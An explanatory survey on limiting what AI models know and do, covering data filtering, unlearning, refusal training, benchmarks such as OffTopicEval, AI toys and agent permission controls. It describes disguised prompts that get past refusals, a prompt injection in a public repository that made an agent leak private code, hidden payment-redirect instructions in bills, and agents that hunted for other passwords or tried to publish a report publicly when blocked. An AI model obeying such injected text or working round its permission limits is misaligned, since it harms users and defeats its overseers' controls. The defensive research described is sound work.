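At the largest size, suppression during training made recovery about 20 times as hard as document filtering alone did. It reduced general ability slightly and biology ability somewhat more. But two million tokens is still a small amount of text, perhaps 15 or 20 books.

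The table seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens, probably mainly because the two studies tested recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical text, which includes vocabulary and style that a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions, and their models were several times larger. A claim that a model "resists" a certain amount of retraining therefore means little unless it specifies how recovery was tested.

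It is also unclear whether larger models will be harder to retrain. For the protein models, the cost of retraining rose with size, both in dollars and as a share of the original training. But Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered language models needed proportionally less retraining, and the table shows no improvement with size for document filtering. All of these experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

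None of them provides a guarantee either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing information does not by itself ensure slow recovery, and that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models can disappear under a different attack. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that their tests could not establish the worst case.

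### Confining a skill to removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A developer who wants to give a vaccine laboratory a model that knows about viruses, and everyone else a model that doesn't, would have to train two. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both from a single training run.

In one experiment, each layer of the model had several small added modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model read a text about viruses, training always adjusted the virus module but only sometimes adjusted the shared parameters. Most of what the model learned about viruses therefore ended up in that module. With the module switched off, the model performed much like one trained without virus texts.

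In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used family of programming languages. It could match five separately filtered models after one training run, with a fifth of their combined training compute. Roland and colleagues point out that four modules allow 16 combinations, and virology performance held steady when the other three modules were on. Turning on only the modules a task needs applies the principle of least privilege to the model's knowledge.

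Modules may also cope better than filtering with imperfect labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that labelling harmful data is expensive and that a large model might learn a dangerous skill from a small amount of mislabelled text. Roland and colleagues tested a related problem by removing the labels from half their data. With its modules off, their model was as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter had let through everything without a label.

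The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they are measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects that had supposedly been removed. If a certain level of skill is dangerous, a big enough model might reach it even with the module off.

Some skills also overlap too much to separate. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not applied the method to its production models when the study appeared in July 2026. Nobody yet knows how the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would affect the separation.

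Filtering and modules both work from a list of what to remove, so neither produces a model that can perform only its intended function. A recipe assistant with no knowledge of virology can still write Python. In the notation used earlier, R stays much larger than P. The developer instead tries to keep everything in H, the set of hazardous behaviours, out of R. That can make a product safer without scoping it, but only against hazards that someone thought to list.

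### Pruning and distillation

Pruning takes a finished general model and deletes the parts that matter least for the intended task. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share parts, so pruning is not an ideal way to narrow a model.

Researchers trained small networks on two separate groups of odd-and-even puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the ability to solve one group. With a little further training, the pruned networks could often still solve some puzzles in the other group. How much of this ability survived varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point. After an extra round of training that pushed the network to use fewer neurons, the ability to solve the unwanted puzzles could not be recovered at any level of pruning.

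Pruning worked well as a way to make small models in tests by Michaud and colleagues. One test required networks to recognise only even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a general network met that standard with fewer neurons and less data than training a new network or using distillation. For Python code, pruning a language model of about one billion parameters and retraining it took much less data than distilling a new model of the same size from a larger teacher.

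In the Python test, deleting parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least useful for Python. This is discouraging for safety because the model apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons that could be kept while the rest were removed. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their pruned digit and Python models could still do, so the experiments show that pruning is efficient, but not that it removes unwanted skills from a language model.

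A possible advantage of distillation is that a student model learns only from its teacher's answers, so it may not acquire skills that the teacher has but never shows. Researchers have used this to make shallow suppression more durable, by training a new model to imitate one that had already undergone unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept, with models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining.

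Michaud and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about all such transfers. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to move a few of them into a small model. But if the model's intelligence comes from one general method, it may be hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove a subject from a model that already knows it. Some methods train the model to give uncertain answers about the subject, and others disrupt its internal processing of text about the subject. Both take far less compute than training a new model, and at first they can look just as effective. In multiple-choice tests by O'Brien and colleagues, an unlearning method called circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering.

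The difference appears when someone trains the model again. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, further training mostly reversed unlearning, while filtering and modules held up much better. Rathi and Radford's largest unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as much retraining as their token-filtered one to regain the targeted knowledge. The unlearned models had evidently kept much of that knowledge and only suppressed it in their output.

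Retraining can also remove a limit by accident. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models gained no knowledge of those threats, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that retrains a model on its own documents after unlearning could remove the limit without noticing.

Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering. It made models worse at using dangerous information even when they were given the answer, so the two methods work well together. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

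### Open weights and hosted models

In practice, the strength of these limits depends on who holds the weights. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users of a hosted model send it text and receive text back without ever holding the weights, so they cannot retrain it unless the host sells fine-tuning as a service.

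Lack of ability is nearly the only limit that remains in place once an open model is released, because a user can delete a system prompt or a separate filter in minutes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences available for such models, though it advises combining filtering with other measures. The protein experiment shows how weak even this defence can be when the missing data are public and the model is small enough to retrain cheaply. The developer needs to estimate, before publishing a model, how much an attacker would have to spend to restore the missing ability, since that cost will probably fall as computing gets cheaper.

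A hosted model doesn't have to withstand retraining by strangers, which makes modules, training-data filtering and even unlearning more useful. The host can also watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw a faulty version. If those measures fail and a user tricks the model into ignoring its instructions, it can reveal much less about a dangerous subject it never learned.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge in text supplied to it, but this weakness can be useful to a host. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that the model may consult only when it is working for a trusted user. The model then lacks that knowledge by default, and the host can grant access one customer at a time. But part of the limit then depends on enforcement, which is only as good as the checks on who counts as trusted.

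### Narrow models that are still dangerous

A model can have very few abilities and still be hazardous. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed the part of a medicine-design model's objective that steered it away from toxic molecules. The model then generated thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons.

That model could not hold a conversation or write software, so it was well scoped by the standard of a kettle, but the hazard was within its scope. A model needs some measure of toxicity to avoid toxic molecules, and the same measure can guide it towards them. Filtering out knowledge of toxicity would not have solved the problem, because it would have made the model worse at designing safe medicines.

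Removing knowledge can create a new hazard in a more ordinary product. If the maker of a recipe assistant filtered out everything about household chemicals as off topic, and a customer then listed bleach among the ingredients, the assistant might treat it as an unfamiliar kind of vinegar. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, which is enough to refuse the whole subject, but they were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A recipe assistant with the same limitation might learn to reject anything that looks like a chemical, probably including baking soda.

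## Restricting what a general-purpose model will answer

Most companies that want a recipe or appointment assistant rent a general-purpose model from its developer, give it a role and tell it to refuse other requests. The model itself can still write Python or suggest a diagnosis, so the product stays in scope only if something prevents those answers.

A company can restrict what a model will answer by writing the limit into the system prompt, running a separate program that checks the topic of each message, training the model to refuse, or monitoring the model's internal activity as it reads a request. Each option usually takes more work than the one before and gives a stronger limit, though a badly trained refusal can be weaker than a system prompt instruction.

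### System prompts

A system prompt takes very little effort to add and works with any model. Lei and colleagues wrote detailed ones for the 21 assistants in their tests. In each prompt, they stated the assistant's purpose, listed allowed and forbidden requests, supplied a stock refusal and gave examples of answers and refusals. They also instructed the model to resist users who tried to override the prompt.

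Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested a much shorter system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." They gave Mistral-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, two separate roles, one handling text, such as summarising articles and continuing stories, and the other doing mathematics and running simple programs. They sent it requests that fitted neither role, such as quiz questions and requests for recipes. With only this prompt to restrict it, the model refused 42% of these requests in the text role and 28% in the mathematics role, even though nobody was trying to trick it.

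### Topic classifiers

A topic classifier is a separate program that labels each message as in or out of scope. If a message is labeled out of scope, the product shows a stock reply and the main model never receives the message. The classifier enforces the limit on scope, and the company can improve the classifier without changing the main model.

The classifier needs context to do this well. "Can I do it on Thursday instead?" is a reasonable message to an appointment assistant, but only the earlier conversation shows what "it" means. Yunis and colleagues call such two-stage designs brittle and easy to get around. A company can add another classifier to check the model's answers, which may catch an off-topic reply even when the request looked innocent. The product then has to hold back each answer until the check finishes.

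### Training a model to refuse

Yunis and colleagues compared the system prompt with five stronger methods, all of which also used the prompt:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers to permitted requests and on the stock refusal for other requests.
- Preference training shows the model an answer and a refusal for the same request and trains it to prefer the right one.
- Circuit breaking, which developers also use for unlearning, leaves the model's internal activity unchanged for permitted requests and disrupts it for others. The output then often turns into repeated words, so the product has to detect this and show a proper message.
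- The fourth method applies fine-tuning and then circuit breaking.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request.

| Method | Unfamiliar requests refused, text role | Unfamiliar requests refused, mathematics role | False blocks, text role | False blocks, mathematics role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42% | 28% | 10% | 16% |
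| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 52% | 1% | 0% |
| Preference training | 54% | 78% | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit breaking | 79% | 96% | 10% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 54% | 64% | 7% | 26% |
| Probe | 91% | 93% | 19% | 4% |

In the text role, the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the model given only the prompt. The refusals used in fine-tuning covered only mathematics problems and simple programs. The fine-tuned model refused 95% of new requests of those kinds, so it had apparently learned to refuse those tasks rather than everything outside its role. In the mathematics role, where the training refusals covered six kinds of task, it refused 52% of the unfamiliar requests.

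The two roles differ in other ways, but Yunis and colleagues isolated the effect of variety in another experiment, keeping the number of refusal examples at 2,048 while spreading them over more kinds of task. As variety increased, fine-tuning became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests. Most methods also worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. A supermarket training a recipe assistant should therefore collect a few refusals on each of many subjects rather than thousands about programming. If it can only collect a narrow set of examples, circuit breaking works better, but it is hard to tune, and small changes in training length can cause large swings in performance.

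None of the methods came close to perfect against prompts designed to defeat them. The system prompt and simple fine-tuning did particularly badly. Fine-tuning mainly changed how the model processed the last part of a prompt, while circuit breaking changed its processing throughout, which may explain why circuit breaking held up better. Fine-tuning also leaves most of a model's old abilities in place, so a request that gets past a trained refusal usually receives a competent answer.

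### Monitoring internal activity

The probe in the table must be trained on examples of off-topic requests, and nobody can collect examples of every subject. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method that learns only from in-scope text. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as company earnings or software updates.

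A language model processes text in a series of layers. The method works as follows:

1. At each layer, the autoencoder converts the model's activity into about 16,000 features, most of them inactive.
2. The method averages the features over the whole text, discards those that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest.
3. Using in-scope texts, it counts how often feature i in one layer occurs with feature j in the next, and estimates the probability p(j | i).
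4. For a new request, it calculates the average of −log p(j | i) over the 100 pairs between each two neighbouring layers, and then averages over the layers.

A high score means the request produces unusual sequences of features, so the product should refuse requests that score above a cut-off the company chooses. Shaheen and Mendelson report how many in-scope texts the method would wrongly block at a cut-off that catches 95% of off-topic texts. They compare the method with a simpler one that needs a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on in-scope text. If the copy predicts a request much better than the original does, the request is probably in scope.

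| In scope | Out of scope | False blocks, autoencoder | False blocks, fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 62% | 0.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 11% | 0.3% |
| One category of news | Other categories | 3% to 51% | 67% to 80% |
| Five tasks, such as playing music | Weather and restaurant bookings | 15% | 15% |
| 150 specific requests | Requests outside the 150 | 83% | 56% |

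These figures are for a model with two billion parameters. The fine-tuned copy was far better at recognising distant subjects, and the autoencoder was better at separating categories of news. Some of the autoencoder's mistakes were understandable, such as accepting a technology story about a computer maker's quarterly loss as business news.

Neither method could handle the 150 specific requests. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that many of these requests activate overlapping features, so the autoencoder can't separate them. A model with nine billion parameters did better but still blocked 48% of in-scope requests. This is a serious weakness for the hospital's appointment assistant, because a question about preparing for a scan is very close to a question about stopping a medicine, which the hospital most needs to catch.

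A company can change a model's internal activity as well as read it. Lei and colleagues measured the difference between a model's activity when it followed its rules and when it followed the opposite rules, then added that difference to the model's activity while it was in use. This improved results for three small models, but the researchers had to search for the right layer and strength for each model and role. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar technique to models that also interpret images, and evaluates it by how well it balances correct and needless refusals.

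### The OffTopicEval score

Lei and colleagues' benchmark, OffTopicEval, combines how often a model answers on-topic questions and how often it refuses off-topic ones into one score. They tested 20 models with downloadable weights and six that only their developers host. Every assistant received 3,351 plain off-topic questions in English and a disguised version of each.

Let A be the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. The score is their harmonic mean,

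S = 2AR / (A + R).

GPT-OSS (120B), an open model from OpenAI, accepted 99.32% of in-scope questions. It refused 80.42% of the plain off-topic questions and 35.82% of the disguised ones, so R is 58.12. Its score is

2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33.

An ordinary average of A and R would be 78.72. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the weaker result, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

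| Hosted model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.05 |

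The best hosted models kept to their roles far better than most open ones, but a model's size and family don't reliably predict how well it will do so. When two open models from the Qwen-3 family were set to write out their reasoning before answering, the one with 30 billion parameters scored 88.64 and the one with 32 billion scored 34.17. A company therefore has to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

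A persistent user could still get an answer from a model with a score of 97. Claude Opus 4.1 answered about 4.8% of the disguised questions. If each new disguise independently had that chance of working, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a product can block someone who keeps trying, but a high refusal rate still offers much less protection than a model's being unable to answer.

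All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from 2026 comes mainly from agents and is mixed. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents each repeated 128 tasks with a clear statement of what they were allowed to change, and none proposed an action outside it. But the drug-discovery agent in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) seldom recognised requests for a type of molecule outside its scope, though the test included only ten such requests. That agent also had to know what it was unable to do, while the coding agents had a written limit for each task.

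### Reminding the model of its role

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's message weakens the effect of the system prompt because the model reads the message just before answering. They tried two simple remedies, each a short text added after the message. One is a reminder to go back to the system prompt. The other is an instruction to restate the request in its simplest form and then respond, which can remove wording that disguises its purpose.

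The reminder raised the score of Llama-3.3 (70B) from 54 to 95. The model refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. GPT-5 had less room to improve, and its score rose from 89.04 to 91.89 with the reminder and to 92.17 with the restatement.

The same reminder made other assistants reject many more in-scope questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate for these questions fell from 97% to 57%, Gemma-3 (27B)'s fell from 74% to 37%, and Mistral (24B)'s, in Hindi, fell from 67% to 19%. A company that tested only whether its assistant refused off-topic questions would have counted all these changes as improvements.

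### Medical advice against instructions

In the United States, software that supports doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it informs their decisions without directing them. Under guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software that gives specific instructions in an emergency counts as a device. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a prompt could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 within these limits.

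The prompt explained the rules and told the models to follow them strictly. The researchers then asked about preventive care and an emergency in each of five medical fields, such as a cardiac arrest in cardiology, and repeated each conversation five times. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 13. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change these overall rates.

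Neither model's final answers on preventive care contained device-like advice. But in four of those conversations, Llama-3 first displayed such advice and then replaced it with a refusal, probably because a separate check had flagged it. The user could have read the advice before it disappeared.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. Some of it, such as calling an ambulance and starting resuscitation, is what any bystander should do, and someone could die if a model refused to give it. Other suggestions, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, were suitable only for trained staff. The judgement seems generous in places, because Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a suspected stroke. First-aid guidance advises against this because the stroke may be a bleed.

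Both models are now old, and the researchers tested only prompt-based restrictions. The experiment still supports the fixed emergency message in the hospital assistant's scope statement, because the message lets the hospital avoid both a model that gives medical orders and one that says nothing.

### AI toys

A toy with a chatbot has to be suitable for small children in every conversation. The US Public Interest Research Group Education Fund, a consumer advocacy organisation, tested four such toys in 2025. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) write that companies had added safeguards, but these "at times, can break down entirely". One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. Combs (2025) reports in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that a teddy bear called Kumma also gave detailed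 instructions for lighting a match.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after its bunny failed a PIRG test in 2025, but PIRG judged that whatever the company changed was not enough. Kumma, whose maker had suspended sales after the 2025 test, had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

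The safeguards on the panda and bunny toys became less reliable as conversations went on. Lei and colleagues similarly found that models refused fewer disguised questions after answering one. A toy maker that tests only single questions will miss this problem, which matters because children may talk to a toy for an hour.

PIRG's testers deliberately raised difficult subjects, so their findings show what the toys can say, but not how often a child will hear it. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that in another assessment, Common Sense Media, which advises parents, found more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children. That share also depends on the questions the testers asked.

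Restricting a toy's answers is hard partly because toy makers start with models meant for adults. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and that major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. The toy maker then has to find and block every unsuitable subject. A talking doll with forty recorded phrases doesn't have this problem. A maker could get much of the same protection by letting the model choose only among replies that people have approved, though the toy would be a less interesting companion.

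Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had criticised. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law, and eBay said that it keeps its policies under review. The trade blog toynews-online.biz reports in *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) that California will pause sales of such toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027. Campaigners are urging states to ban them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

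### Whether a harmless off-topic answer matters

Yunis and colleagues noted in 2024 that some shopping assistants gave coding advice, two years before reports that Chipotle's ordering bot had written Python. Nobody is hurt when a restaurant's bot writes a program, and the company loses only a little money. A critic could reasonably say that calling this a safety failure makes the term meaningless.

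Lei and colleagues' experiments only partly support their claim that any off-topic answer, even a harmless one, shows a loss of control. One lapse made others more likely, but they did not test whether a model that answers harmless off-topic questions is also more likely to give dangerous answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the plain off-topic questions, but it may still refuse to help with a crime, because developers train models to refuse such requests in any role.

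The critic's case is weaker for regulated software because, as Zhou points out, even correct advice can break the rules there. Whether an off-topic answer is harmless therefore depends on the product as well as the answer.

For the maker of a recipe assistant, the Python program is mainly a reason to test whether the assistant also gives other answers its system prompt forbids, such as advice on mixing household chemicals.

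### The cost in false blocks

Most people who open a recipe assistant want a recipe, so even a low rate of false blocks can affect more users than the leaks that blocking prevents. Suppose an assistant built on GPT-5 receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them off topic. The table applies Lei and colleagues' rates to these messages, with and without the added request to restate the question.

| | GPT-5 alone | With restatement |
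|---|---|---|
| In-scope messages wrongly refused | 93 | 157 |
| Off-topic messages answered, if all are plain | 3 | 2 |
| Off-topic messages answered, if all are disguised | 73 | 51 |

The restatement prevents one leak if nobody disguises a request and 22 if everyone does, and it wrongly turns away 64 more customers in either case. The restatement scores better in both cases because disguised questions account for half of the refusal rate used in the score, however rare they are in practice.

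A restaurant would probably leave out the restatement. A hospital might use it if the leaks included advice about medicines, and could limit the cost by applying it only to messages that mention a drug or a symptom. A patient whom the assistant wrongly refuses would still see the clinic's phone number, but someone would have to answer the extra calls.

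## Restricting what an agent can do: tools and permissions

A recipe assistant that only writes text does harm only if someone follows its advice. An agent can place an order, send a message or delete a file itself. But each of these actions is a tool call that ordinary software has to carry out, and the software can block it no matter how the model arrived at it. Designers can therefore usually limit an agent's actions more firmly than a model's answers.

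### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended the principle of least privilege together with complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. A system needs both, because a narrow permission has no effect on calls that skip the check.

Agents often have far more access than a job requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository caused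 an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A read-only token limited to the one repository would have prevented this.

Least privilege is not enough when the job itself requires a dangerous permission. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. To store them, it had permission to write to the directory where it was installed, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could not write to the billing file themselves, but they could choose the file where the compiler put debugging information. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission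 to write there.

Lecture notes from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, point out that the compiler had authority from the customer to write to the customer's directory and authority from the company to write to the company's files. It used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request, and nothing in the system kept the two authorities separate.

An agent that pays bills needs permission to pay, and it has to read bills written by strangers. If a bill contains a hidden instruction to use another account, the agent may follow it with its owner's authority, and the bank would then receive a valid payment order from an authorised customer.

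### Why the check belongs outside the model

A system prompt could tell an agent never to pay an unfamiliar account, but text that misleads the model about a bill can also mislead it about that rule.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put the check in a separate program between the agent and the services it uses. An exchange works as follows:

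1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The program identifies the agent from information that the agent cannot edit, and looks up the rules for it.
3. It passes the call on, narrows it, holds it for a decision from outside, or refuses it.
4. When the service replies, the program removes records and fields that the agent should not see.

The program that checks the agent's calls against the rules also holds the password for the service, so the agent cannot bypass the program. Like an oven's thermal cut-out, this protection does not depend on predicting what the model will do, so it works the same whether a bad call comes from an attack, a mistake or excessive zeal. It holds only if all calls pass through the program, the agent cannot change the rules, and the rules are right.

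Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested a simplified version on mock copies of two business systems. All the agents had prompts telling them the rules, and some also had the external check. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials with four models, the failure rate was 57.6% with prompts alone and 0.2% with the check.

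The agents fulfilled 60.9% of tasks, down from 79.1%. Part of that loss was work they had previously finished by breaking a rule, since the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. The check did not stop every leak. Four answers contained a protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other data, and in another trial an agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. This fits Schneider's point that a monitor cannot fully enforce a ban on leaking information.

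### Five levels of permission

Suppose someone asks an agent to pay a $100 electricity bill and gives it the file containing the bill. A designer can limit the agent at five levels.

| Level | Limit in this example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The payment tool appears only after the user has confirmed the recipient | The agent misuses the tool once it appears |
| Calls allowed | The agent may make a payment but not change the account's settings | The agent pays the wrong person |
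| Arguments | $100, to the account on this bill, once | The bill itself is fraudulent |
| Data returned | The bank returns the balance, not the full payment history | The agent infers something from the balance |
| Authority passed on | A sub-agent that reads the bill cannot pay | The sub-agent misreports the bill |

Most systems show an agent all its tools at every step. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) instead show it a risky tool only when the next step needs that tool and a trusted source has confirmed that its use is authorised. They tested this on an artificial set of 100 tools, 26 of them risky, using a simple program that obeyed every hidden instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible. Showing only tools useful for the next step reduced the success rate to 25%, and also requiring confirmation for risky tools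 reduced it to zero. Tests with seven language models also gave 25% without the confirmation requirement and zero with it.

The zero follows almost automatically from the design, because an agent cannot call a tool that the system has withheld. It holds only if the system also refuses calls to hidden tools, since an agent might guess a tool's name. Iyer and Babu also show that the defence fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation, for example if text in an email can mark a recipient as confirmed. The defence also does not restrict the arguments an agent passes to a tool that is already available.

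Authority should only shrink as one agent hands work to another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review research on chains that run from a person through a main agent and its sub-agents to a tool. If A(x) is the set of actions that x may take for this task, a sound chain satisfies

A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(main agent) ⊆ A(person).

A main agent instructs a sub-agent in the same form in which a person instructs the main agent, so it is easy to mistake the main agent's instructions for the person's. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if this second model was given only the sub-agent's conversation, a task the main agent had invented would look fully authorised. The second model therefore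 reviews a task when the main agent hands it over. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it, but if it finds a problem at that point, it only attaches a warning.

### Permission to pay is not permission to pay anyone

A list of allowed tools can say that the agent may use the payment tool. An attacker who changes only the recipient stays within that list. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking and prevent it by giving the agent a permission for a specific payment:

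tool = payment, recipient = BillPay, amount = $100, uses = 1.

Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into such permissions. Each sensitive value must appear in the request or come from a source the request names, such as the bill file. The agent can choose less important values, such as a payment note. Ordinary software then compares every proposed call with the permissions. A payment of $100 to "Mallory" fails because the recipient is not the permitted one, and a second payment to BillPay fails because the permission allows only one. Agents that share the task also share this limit, so they cannot each pay the bill.

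Li and colleagues collected 285 proposals that should have been refused and added the checks one at a time.

| Checks applied | Improper proposals accepted, of 285 |
|---|---|
| Right tool | 254 |
| And value from the right source | 231 |
| And right stage of the task | 118 |
| And uses remaining | 5 |

All 227 legitimate proposals passed at every stage. The sizes of the drops mean little, because the researchers added many proposals made at the wrong stage and many repeats of used-up permissions. But the table shows that each check stops improper calls that the others accept.

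In a separate test with Llama-3.3 (70B), removing the checks on arguments from the full system raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. The agent's task completion rate under attack rose only from 44.3% to 45.0%.

All five proposals that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The account details came from the right source, so no check on their origin could have caught the problem, though a bank might catch it by telephoning the landlord.

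### How one general tool undoes narrow limits

If an agent's tools give it access to the sets of behaviour R₁, R₂ and R₃, the agent can reach at least R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ R₃. If one of these sets is enormous, narrowing the others does little to restrict the agent.

A command line can let an agent bypass the limits on its other tools because it can start almost any program. An agent that may pay only BillPay through the payment tool could write a short script that contacts the bank directly, if it can find a password on the computer. If a browser is logged in to the bank, the agent could also fill in the bank's own payment form. The payment tool's limits would still apply to payments made through that tool, but not to these.

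A rule can look narrow and still permit nearly everything. A programmer might let an agent run Python without asking, to save time on small scripts, but a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet and start other programs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of command-line users of Claude Code had allowed it to run any command by June 2026. Another 43% had rules, such as one for Python, that are practically equivalent. Auto mode doesn't apply these rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass its checker.

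An agent may find such routes without any attacker, while trying to finish the job it was given. In one case from Anthropic, an agent that could not log in to a service began searching the computer for other passwords. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the checker stopped it.

A designer who has to give an agent a command line can still limit what the agent can do with it. The agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no banking password and no internet connection, and the bank can set its own limit on payments. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new ability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. When the work is predictable, a tool that only runs one fixed set of tests is a better choice than a command line.

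Several narrow tools can also be dangerous together. The reported GitHub attack needed access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". Each is harmless enough alone, and removing any one would have stopped the theft. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse an agent's permissions together as well as one by one. The same problem arises when the permissions are split among agents that exchange messages.

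### Permissions by role and by task

Companies usually give employees permissions by role. Someone in finance can read invoices, query the database and send email all day, whether or not the current task requires it. Changing permissions for every task would take too much work. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much difference this makes. The study uses a fictional company with six departments and 600 invented tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs. There are fifteen permissions, weighted by risk: four count for three points, eight for two and three for one. An agent with all of them therefore carries

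4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points.

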